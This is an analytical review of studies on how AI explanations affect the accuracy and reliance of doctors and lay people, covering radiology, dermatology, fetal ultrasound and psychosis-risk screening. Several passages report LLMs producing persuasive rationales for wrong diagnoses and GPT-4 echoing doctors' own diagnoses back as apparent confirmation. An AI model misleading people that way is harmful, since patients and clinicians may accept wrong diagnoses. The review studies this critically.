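One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine, and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step text went through her symptoms and scans and ended with a diagnosis of ocular melanoma that had spread. The list had metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma. The standard output gave the diagnosis as metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", which is a kind of uveal melanoma.

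| | Standard output | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the advice (words) | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's main diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI (percentage points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

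The last two rows show ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct explanations separately from cases with incorrect ones. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning never combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, so that cell has only one figure.

Only the step-by-step reasoning gave a statistically significant gain over having no AI. It also beat the list by 9.7 points and the standard output by 7.2. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true benefit over the standard output could be very small or very large.

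Doctors learn to list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but here the list seems to have had the opposite effect. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. In three of the seven cases where this happened, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. They add that a list may be more suitable when the model is more accurate. GPT-4 was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025.

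### Where the advantage came from

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. This is plausible in comparison with the list, but their figures don't support an advantage over the standard output. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the standard output. These percentages also come from very few cases. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong for four patients with step-by-step reasoning, five with the standard output and seven with the list, and these were not all the same patients.

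The radiologists' response to faulty reasoning is another reason for doubt. If they had checked each step, they should have followed a correct diagnosis less often when its explanation contained mistakes. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed correct diagnoses in 94.0% of cases when the explanation contained mistakes and 90.8% when it did not. With the standard output, the figures were 81.2% and 90.1%. Radiologists may have found the longer text persuasive enough to accept correct diagnoses despite its mistakes. That improved their accuracy here but would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong.

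Some of the advantage also came from GPT-4 itself, because asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more correct diagnosis in 20. If 90% of radiologists followed that extra diagnosis and all of them would otherwise have been wrong, it alone would raise the group's accuracy by 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point difference. The real contribution was probably smaller, because some radiologists would have been right anyway.

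Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard output. Second, they looked only at the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, and the advantage was no longer significant. The sentence reporting these results is garbled, but accuracy appears to have been 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. These percentages fit the group sizes if only eight of the 20 cases qualified. With so few cases and so little room for improvement, the second analysis is weak evidence that the format made no difference, but it leaves open how much of the overall advantage came from the explanation.

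The result also depends on what else the researchers adjusted for. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills, they report a 7.0-point advantage over the standard output, which was no longer statistically significant. The paper gives identical figures for a second comparison, so one of the two may be a mistake. Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the advantage to 2.5 points. That adjustment may remove too much of the advantage, because a step-by-step explanation has to be longer than a diagnosis alone.

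The standard output averaged 63 words and often included a brief rationale, as in the case of the woman with melanoma. The experiment therefore at least sometimes compared a long explanation with a short one rather than with a prediction alone, which may understate the benefit of having any explanation. It also didn't test whether the written steps faithfully described how GPT-4 had reached its diagnosis.

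The radiologists rated the advice about equally helpful in all three groups, so a survey of them would not have shown that the list led to many more errors than step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the four groups, so even with the best format, radiologists rejected some advice they should have taken.

### Reliance measured by behaviour

A numerical estimate is harder to judge as right or wrong than a diagnosis of melanoma, because nearly all estimates are wrong by some amount. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) report a study at the University of Oxford of AI that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They compared the model's error with the error in the clinician's own estimate before she saw the model's advice, rather than choosing a cut-off for "correct".

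| Clinician's behaviour | Model closer to the true age than she was | Model no closer than she was |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the model's estimate | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Did not move towards it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

In symbols, let *y* be the true age, *p*₁ and *p*₂ the clinician's estimates before and after seeing the advice, and *m* the model's estimate. She relied on the model if

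$$|p_2 - m| < |p_1 - m|$$

and she had good reason to do so if

$$|m - y| < |p_1 - y|$$

Her reliance is appropriate when both statements are true or both are false. Suppose the fetus is 210 days old, the clinician first estimates 196 days and the model estimates 214. The model's error is four days and hers is 14, so she should move her estimate towards the model's.

This definition of overreliance depends on a clinician's behaviour rather than the accuracy of her final answer, so a change that improves her answer can still count as overreliance. For example, if the correct answer is 210 days, and she first estimates 214 while the model estimates 204, the model's error is larger than hers. Any move towards the model's estimate therefore counts as overreliance, even a move to exactly 210. This can happen when the clinician and the model err in opposite directions, because a compromise can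 then be more accurate than either estimate.

Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age from 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They had only the images at first, then also the model's estimate, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of training images that the model rated as similar to parts of the new image, with heat maps marking the matching areas. The average error was 23.5 days with the images alone, 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. Appropriate reliance rose only from 65.8% to 69.2% of estimates, which could be due to chance.

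The effect of the explanations varied widely between participants. With them, six of the ten participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. Another of the four said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error).

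That agreement between ratings and performance is unusual. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues of prescribing decisions, in which the self-reported usefulness of explanations did not correlate with their influence. The Oxford study had only ten participants, so its correlation could easily be weaker in a larger group. The sonographers had little experience of the task, because they normally measure a fetus rather than judge its age by eye. All of them saw the explanations last, after two rounds of practice.

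When participants saw explanations, their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, but their trust in the model did not. Over the course of the study, they became less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own work, with average agreement falling from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. The researchers were studying how explanations build trust and had expected the opposite.

### Clinical features and cited sources

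Explanations in a doctor's own terms have done somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) used a model trained on features that dermatologists look for in a suspicious mole. The model named the feature it detected with the most confidence and marked where it appeared. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's prediction alone, and later the same images with the explanation added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which they correctly identified melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

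The gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Since the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested a similar system and found no significant gain. That system displayed every feature the model had detected, including low-confidence ones, and Chanda and colleagues suspect that this confused its users.

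Eye-tracking partly shows how the dermatologists used the advice. They fixed their gaze on more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 compared with 14.2 without an explanation and 22.7 compared with 16.7 with one. Disagreement seems to have made them look harder. It is less clear that the explanation made the work easier, since they looked at more points when they had one, though there was also more on the screen to look at.

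An LLM can also support its answer by citing medical sources, which the doctor can check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them about diagnosis. After answering, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

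The researchers measured reliance in two ways, using only cases where the advice could make a difference. Physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. The neurosurgeons in the glioma experiment adopted correct advice less often (38%) and resisted incorrect advice more often (84%), though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

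Both rates depended strongly on what the physicians thought of the sources.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking the sources was generally useful, because CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated them found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% when they did not. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is worrying because a citation looks like evidence from outside the model, and a doctor who reads it may feel she has verified the answer.

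The figures don't prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds, because every physician saw CORA's answer with citations. A physician who already found the answer convincing might have judged its sources more generously, even though Chanda and colleagues repeatedly told participants to judge the sources separately from the answer. Researchers could test the effect of citations by giving some physicians a wrong answer with a misleading source and others the same answer without the source.

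### Evidence from routine care

In all these experiments, physicians worked on stored cases or in simulations, where a mistake could not harm a patient. They also saw far more wrong advice than a well-tested system should give. Frequent errors make the experiments efficient, but may also make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. A radiologist who has seen a system succeed hundreds of times may look less carefully at its explanations, or may have learned which ones to distrust.

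Since December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used software that recommends insulin doses and explains its recommendations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports an experiment in which eight clinicians assessed the records of 40 patients, to compare no AI, a recommendation alone and a recommendation with an explanation. The experiment tested treatment decisions outside daily care, and the software's use in the hospital doesn't show that its explanations improve those decisions.

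Spitzer and colleagues leave field experiments to future research. A trial in routine care would have to randomise doctors or patients to predictions with or without explanations, and wait for a reliable final diagnosis. It would also have to be large. If an AI is wrong about 5% of patients, a trial with 1,000 patients would include about 50 wrong predictions, or 25 in each group. If doctors corrected 40% of the errors without explanations and 60% with them, the difference would be five patients, which could easily arise by chance.

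## A comparison of lay people and physicians given the same formats

Most people worried about a mole can't check an AI's explanation against years of experience, as a radiologist can. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same four explanation formats on lay people and primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia University's DBMI, repeats the two main results for lay people, a gain of about 13 points and a loss of about 21. The preprint gives more detailed figures.

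### Two tasks and four formats

The 623 lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They first read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and practised on two images. Each person then judged 12 photographs from a pool split evenly between melanomas and nevi, and half of the photographs in the pool showed dark skin. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly, close to its usual accuracy.

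The 153 physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, using a list of 445 skin diseases for help. Most photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. A group of 320 medical students did the same task. The AI diagnosed 79% of these photographs correctly on average, but only because the researchers selected images to produce that rate. In ordinary testing, its balanced accuracy for the four main diseases was 47.8%. The physicians' overall gain from AI is therefore weak evidence of how this model would perform in a clinic.

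Each participant saw one of four formats:

- the prediction with the model's confidence and no further explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- three similar images from the training data, all with the predicted diagnosis
- a text rationale of a few bullet points by GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images.

The researchers' own model made the diagnosis. They then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the model's prediction, right or wrong, and told it to list visible reasons for that prediction. GPT-4V had no information about how the other model had worked, so its explanation could be plausible but would match the model's actual process only by chance. This arrangement helped the experiment by keeping the prediction for each photograph the same in every format.

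The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In the human-first condition, participants judged each photograph alone and then again with the advice. In the AI-first condition, they saw the advice immediately, then reconsidered their answer after the advice had disappeared. Only human-first participants gave an answer before seeing any advice, so the before-and-after comparisons appear to be based on their answers. The four formats and two orders make eight combinations, with an average of about 80 lay people and 20 physicians in each.

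### Lay people gained more and lost more with text

AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points, meaning fewer false alarms. For melanomas, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The table shows how much accuracy changed with each format, in percentage points.

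| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Patients often ask for plain language, and here plain-language text had the largest effect on lay people's accuracy, raising it most when the AI was right and lowering it most when the AI was wrong. The gap between these two changes was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 points with the prediction alone. The 11.3-point difference between the gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but text's larger gain and larger loss were not significant separately. This is reasonable evidence that text made lay people follow the AI more, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

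Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were, but lay people did not seem to notice differences in quality. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text still improved accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. When the AI was wrong, its text could still describe the mole well, and texts that the dermatologists had rated highly lowered accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did.

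One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with an unusual appearance, which the AI had labelled a melanoma. GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That accurately describes many dysplastic moles, but asymmetry is also the first item on the melanoma checklist the participants had just learned. A lay reader could find the asymmetry in the photograph and feel that she had checked the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs in its explanations and more often cited a warning sign that was only partly present or hard to see.

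Text explanations also made confidence a less reliable guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the published study, Zewe reports that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had an LLM's explanation.

Some of this harm may come from the instruction to give reasons for only one answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared one-sided explanations with two-sided ones, which gave reasons for and against the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, the odds that a user accepted its answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided version. Users still rated the one-sided version more helpful. Xu and colleagues did not test a two-sided text, which for the mole might have added that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

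### When the average gain hides a loss

The overall gain from text follows from the two separate effects. The AI was right about 10 photographs in 12 and wrong about two, so the average change is

$$13.4 \times \frac{10}{12} - 21.1 \times \frac{2}{12} \approx 7.7$$

A less accurate AI would shift the balance. Let *p* be the proportion of photographs the AI gets right, and suppose that each effect stays the same size. Text then beats having no AI if

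$$13.4p > 21.1(1-p)$$

which is true when *p* is above about 61%. To compare text with the prediction alone, subtract the effects of the prediction. Text adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and costs another 6.5 when it is wrong, so it does better if

$$4.8p > 6.5(1-p)$$

or when *p* is above about 58%. The prediction alone needs an AI that is right about 63% of the time to beat no AI at all. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, text would therefore do slightly better than the bare prediction, but people would do better still with neither.

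These thresholds are rough. The 4.8 and 6.5 are the two differences that were not significant on their own, and the effects would probably change. People might stop following an AI if they noticed it was often wrong, and a different model would make different mistakes.

At the AI's accuracy in the experiment, the text format performs much better on average. Suppose 1,200 people each submit one photograph, and the AI is right for 1,000 of them.

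| Change in correct answers compared with no AI | Prediction alone | Text rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who receive a right prediction | +86 | +134 |
| 200 people who receive a wrong prediction | −29 | −42 |
| All 1,200 people | +57 | +92 |

Choosing a text explanation over the bare prediction produces 35 more correct answers overall, but 13 more wrong answers among the 200 people with a wrong prediction. These people cannot tell whether their prediction is right.

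The calculation also counts every error equally. Someone who mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma may make an unnecessary trip to the doctor, while someone who misses a melanoma may leave a cancer untreated. If missed cancers count for more, the AI has to be more accurate on melanomas before a persuasive explanation is worth having. Outside the experiment, far fewer than half of the moles people photograph are melanomas, so an AI could be right most of the time and still miss many of the melanomas.

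### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of photographs. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone brought the largest gain, at 25.8 points, followed by heat maps (21.6), similar images (21.0) and text (17.7). The 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and text was not statistically significant, although Zewe writes that clinicians "performed best" with only a prediction. The confidence interval for the gap runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better.

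Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about two points in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted bad advice by relying on their own training. That may be partly true, but the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and could not fall far. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions and, at her usual accuracy, would have averaged about 0.3 correct answers on those cases. If she replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, she followed bad advice without lowering her score. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

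Text had a clearer benefit for the physicians' confidence. With text, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, confidence also stayed closer to accuracy with text than with the other formats. A physician whose confidence tracks her accuracy knows better when to refer a patient or order a biopsy. However, the reported p-value fits a sample of about 26, so the correlation is probably across that many physicians. If so, it shows that the more confident physicians were more often right, but not that each physician knew which of her own diagnoses to doubt.

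The AI had been trained to perform similarly on light and dark skin, and the researchers also tested whether it made its users' accuracy more equal. The accuracy gap in favour of light skin narrowed from 3.3 to 1.7 points among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians, but the narrowing was not statistically significant in either group.

### What the medical students add

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so the difference between them could reflect the task rather than their training. The medical students help separate these explanations because they did the same task as the physicians but had less experience. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

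Xu and colleagues counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were statistically significant.

This measure does not distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. A physician who ignores the AI and gets 11.5% of photographs right has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both of two photographs that the AI also gets wrong. If she gets any other photograph right, she will usually count as deferential without having followed any advice. A lay person who ignored the AI and got 69.7% right would miss both only 9% of the time.

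The same problem affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people were less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%), and so were deferential physicians. Less accurate participants may well defer more, but they are also more likely to be classed as deferential because of their own mistakes. Counting how often people changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one, as the researchers in the glioma experiment did, would avoid this problem.

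The students' results are therefore some evidence that expertise protects against bad advice, but the comparison is incomplete. No lay people tried the physicians' task, and no physicians sorted melanomas from moles, where they would have had more correct answers that bad advice could change.

### Whether the AI or the person goes first

Participants who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate in the first round, by 5.4 points among lay people and 22.6 among physicians, because the others had not yet received any help. By the end of the second round, the order made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

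Seeing the AI's advice first may have affected how much people deferred to it. The proportion of deferential lay people was higher in the AI-first group with every format, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among physicians, the largest increase was with text, at 19.0 points, which Columbia DBMI describes as "particularly strong deference". But none of the differences was statistically significant, and after adjustment the physicians' figure fell to 12.1 points (confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6). The groups also differed in more than order, because the AI-first participants gave their final answers with the advice hidden, while the human-first participants could still see it.

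Xu and colleagues sensibly recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but another trial points the other way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with theirs, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when GPT-4 gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher when GPT-4 went first, which was statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored nearly 90%, so deferring to it was usually a good choice. Again, the average scores don't show what happened in the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

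Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor can influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked whether GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first and in 3% when GPT-4 had gone first. A doctor who shares her opinion with an LLM and gets it back may mistake this for confirmation. The skin model saw only the photograph, so the doctor's opinion could not affect its output. A hospital that wants two independent opinions would have to withhold the doctor's answer until the LLM had given its own.

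### Why text helped radiologists more

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy by 7.2 points over a short answer, while text had no detectable effect for the primary care physicians. The radiologists' confidence interval starts at 0.3 points and the physicians' ends at 4.4, so a small benefit from text would fit both results, though the difference between the groups may still be real.

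GPT-4 produced both the diagnoses and the explanations shown to radiologists, and asking it to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V could only explain predictions that another model had already made, so its explanations could not improve the advice.

The radiologists also had more information to check the text against. GPT-4 could connect a symptom in the patient's history with a finding on the scan. GPT-4V had only a photograph and instructions to be as brief as possible, and its bullet points mostly described what the physician could already see.

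The physicians also differed in expertise. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, on cases that mostly required only textbook knowledge. The primary care physicians were working outside theirs and had less than half as much experience, six years on average. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues did become slightly more accurate with explanations, but those explanations used dermatologists' own criteria, so expertise may not be the whole reason. Giving dermatologists GPT-4V's text with a fixed prediction would help to separate the effect of expertise from that of the type of explanation.

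Experiments outside medicine suggest that it matters whether readers can check the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. With an LLM's explanation, participants agreed with 89.2% of correct predictions, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the prediction. They also recovered from 47.5% of wrong predictions, compared with 27.5%. Unlike in the mole experiment, text helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. An LSAT question contains the facts needed to test an argument, whereas judging whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter takes training. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, explanations increased reliance on the AI without improving average accuracy, and fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations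 were persuasive.

### Volunteers are not patients

The lay participants were volunteers recruited online who judged photographs of strangers. A patient waiting for her own result has more at stake. She might examine an explanation more carefully, or accept a reassuring one because she wants it to be true, and the experiment cannot show which. She also knows whether the mole has grown or started to bleed. Such changes are the E, for "evolving", in the ABCDE rule, and a single photograph cannot show them.

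Participants had to choose between "melanoma" and "mole", a choice that Xu and colleagues acknowledge people at home do not usually face. People at home have to decide whether to see a doctor, and they can make an appointment even if they suspect that a mole is harmless. A wrong explanation would do less harm than the accuracy figures suggest to someone who still sees a doctor, and more to someone it dissuades from going.

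Better answers on a photograph task may not lead to better decisions about care. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports a separate trial in which people who used an AI tool correctly identified 22.8% of skin conditions, compared with 7.9% for people who searched the web. The AI users were also more confident, but they had no better understanding of what to do next.

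## How participants' comments have changed explanation interfaces

An experiment can show that an explanation failed, but designers often need participants' comments to learn why. For example, one doctor can't tell what a coloured box marks, and another doesn't know the disease codes on the screen. Designers collect such comments, revise the explanation and, ideally, test it again.

### From a comment to a revision

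Some teams collect comments through a free-text box at the end of a questionnaire. The box is easy to add and can reach hundreds of people, but the answers tend to be short and researchers can't ask what the writer meant. Other teams run think-aloud sessions, where participants say what they are looking at and what puzzles them as they use the interface, so researchers hear about confusion that participants might have forgotten by the end. In workshops, participants can react to one another's ideas and sketch alternatives, though a confident speaker can sway the rest.

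The researchers then code the comments by attaching a short label to each remark and grouping the labels into themes. Xie, Chen and Gao (2019), in *Outlining the Design Space of Explainable Intelligent Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, coded interviews with six Californian doctors about how they use patient data. They drew 60 labels and 201 quotations from the transcripts, and kept comparing the labels as they worked. The main theme was how doctors prioritise conflicting information, such as a scan that doesn't fit the symptoms. Counting how many people raised each theme is useful, but a problem that only one person mentions can be more serious than one raised by ten.

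Next, the team has to decide which part of the explanation each comment concerns. The four layers proposed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues are a convenient guide. Suppose four doctors comment on the SHAP chart for the woman with the cough:

- "I can't tell which bar is longer" concerns the format, and a better scale would solve it.
- "I'd like to see her temperature when I point at the fever bar" concerns communication.
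- "What speaks against pneumonia?" concerns abstraction, because the chart needs different content.
- "Where is her asthma?" concerns generation. The model has no information about asthma, so the team would have to retrain it or state the omission on the screen.

Finally, the team makes the change and tests the new version. A good retest compares it with the old one and recruits people who didn't make the suggestions, since participants may favour their own ideas. Some teams, like the Norwegian developers of the cerebral palsy software, start with very little on the screen and add to it.

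### Psychosis risk: from word charts to narratives

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding young people at high risk of psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality. The system uses the transcript of a standard clinical interview to label the person as healthy or at clinical high risk, which is a warning state rather than a diagnosis.

Software divides the transcript into the interview's 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt. An LLM rewrites each part as a third-person summary. A smaller language model classifies each summary, and the majority classification becomes the label. SHAP then scores the words in the summaries by how far they pushed the classification towards high risk.

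The standard ways to show these values are a bar chart of the most influential words and a text with every word coloured. Neither suits a psychiatrist, who reasons about symptoms. The word "guilt" on a chart could come from a person overwhelmed by guilt or from one who denied feeling any. After consulting clinicians, the team added three formats:

- a symptom chart, with one bar for each symptom area
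- the single summary sentence with the highest average value
- a narrative of a few sentences with a quotation from the interview, written by Qwen3-4B, a small LLM.

The system needed text divided by symptom to produce the symptom chart, so adding the chart required more than a change to the display. Dividing the text also raised the accuracy of one version of the classifier from 83.9% to 91.8%. The lower figure is barely better than labelling every transcript high risk, since 83.6% of them came from people at high risk.

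Twenty-eight experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, rated how interpretable they found seven displays.

| Display | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Text with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Symptom chart | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Single sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

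The experts clearly preferred the new formats to the word charts. The questionnaire's introduction called the system's accuracy "very exciting" and invited respondents to join the paper as clinical advisers, which may have made their ratings more generous, but this would have raised the word charts' ratings too. The ratings of the top four displays did not differ significantly, so the survey gives no good reason to choose the chart with a narrative over the single sentence, which doesn't need a second LLM to rewrite it.

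The experts could also suggest changes to the graphs, the text and anything else. Fong and colleagues sorted 20 comments into eight themes. Assigning the themes to layers, which they did not do, shows how much work each request would take.

| Theme | Comments | Layer | What a revision would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and text together | 6 | Format | Show both on one screen |
| More concise text | 4 | Format | Bullet points instead of paragraphs |
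| Structured symptom tables | 3 | Abstraction | Details such as distress and frequency for each symptom |
| Clearer definition of the experience | 2 | Abstraction | A more specific description |
| Clearer model inputs and outputs | 2 | Abstraction | A statement of what the system read |
| Overview of several symptoms | 1 | Abstraction | More than one symptom in the text |
| Scale of risk severity | 1 | Generation | A severity estimate, not just one of two labels |
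| Data access and governance | 1 | None | A policy on who can see the data |

The most common theme, a wish for graph and text together, accounts for 30% of the comments. In a larger group of similar experts, its share might be anywhere from roughly 15% to 52% (95% interval). The theme also adds little information beyond the ratings, because the experts had just seen a chart with a narrative and given it the highest score.

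Some rarer comments are more informative. One expert wasn't sure whether the system had read the full transcript or only a summary, a doubt that ratings would not have revealed. The distinction matters because the classifier reads only summaries written by an LLM.

The counts also depend on judgement about which theme each comment fits. Fong and colleagues quote a request for "a global picture of several symptoms" as an example of wanting clearer definitions, but it seems to fit the overview theme better. Moving that one comment would double the number of comments in the overview theme and halve the number in the definitions theme.

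The rise from 2.18 to 4.32 came from consulting clinicians before the survey. The 20 comments came afterwards, and nobody has yet tested a version based on them. Fong and colleagues plan to refine the text and charts, pilot the interface at 24 sites and consult patients too.

### Whether the narratives are faithful

Fong and colleagues checked the narratives with software that looks for contradictions between two texts, but they do not specify which text they compared the narratives with. The software found that 6.76% of the statements were contradicted. If each sentence makes one statement and the errors are independent, about 19% of three-sentence narratives would contain at least one contradiction.

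Even a narrative with no contradictions may not reflect how the classifier reached its label. SHAP selects the symptom, so the narrative starts from something that influenced the classification. But Qwen then adds neighbouring sentences and a quotation from the transcript, which was not part of the classifier's input. In the paper's example, the most influential sentence is about constantly dwelling on past problems, but the narrative also mentions intense, unexplained guilt at least once a week. The mention of guilt may be accurate to the interview, but the guilt may have had little effect on the label.

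The label depends on a vote among 15 parts, which makes the symptom chart easy to misread. If ten parts vote for high risk, removing the one with the tallest bar leaves nine votes against five, and the label stays the same. A clinician could easily mistake that bar for the deciding reason.

False alarms are a greater concern. One version of the classifier labelled about 19% of the healthy participants' transcripts as high risk. Qwen is instructed to describe a given symptom and find a quotation that clearly illustrates it, even when the label is wrong, so it could present a healthy person's ordinary worry as a symptom. In the mole experiment, GPT-4V similarly gave reasons supporting wrong predictions. The survey of 28 experts did not test whether clinicians would notice a false alarm.

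### Too much on the screen

Clinicians can find an explanation exhausting even when they asked for it. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, studied a model that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit, in this case a heart attack, from those at past visits. The first interface was a grid of dots, with a row for each diagnosis and a column for each visit. Blue dots marked the diagnoses that mattered to the prediction, yellow dots marked absent diagnoses that would have changed it, and grey dots marked the rest. A sentence beside the grid listed the reasons, with their International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes.

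The 41 participants included 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each estimated the risk for two patients before and after seeing the model's advice, which came with an explanation for only one of the patients. Their estimates moved a median of 12% of the way towards the model's answer without the explanation and 33% with it. The researchers counted the model's answer as a risk of 100%, so a nurse who started at 40% would move to about 47% without the explanation and 60% with it. Ratings of trust, confidence and intention to use the system did not change significantly.

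These figures suggest that the explanation influenced people without making them like the system more, and participants' comments help explain why. They liked having more information in principle but complained of "slight information overload" and slower decisions. They found the codes confusing and wanted ordinary sentences. One wrote, "It is not an explanation, it just highlights the higher risk codes". Others wanted more information, including the time between visits, test results, age, weight and family history. Many also wanted to know how reliable the prediction was.

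Panigutti and colleagues responded by revealing the information in stages:

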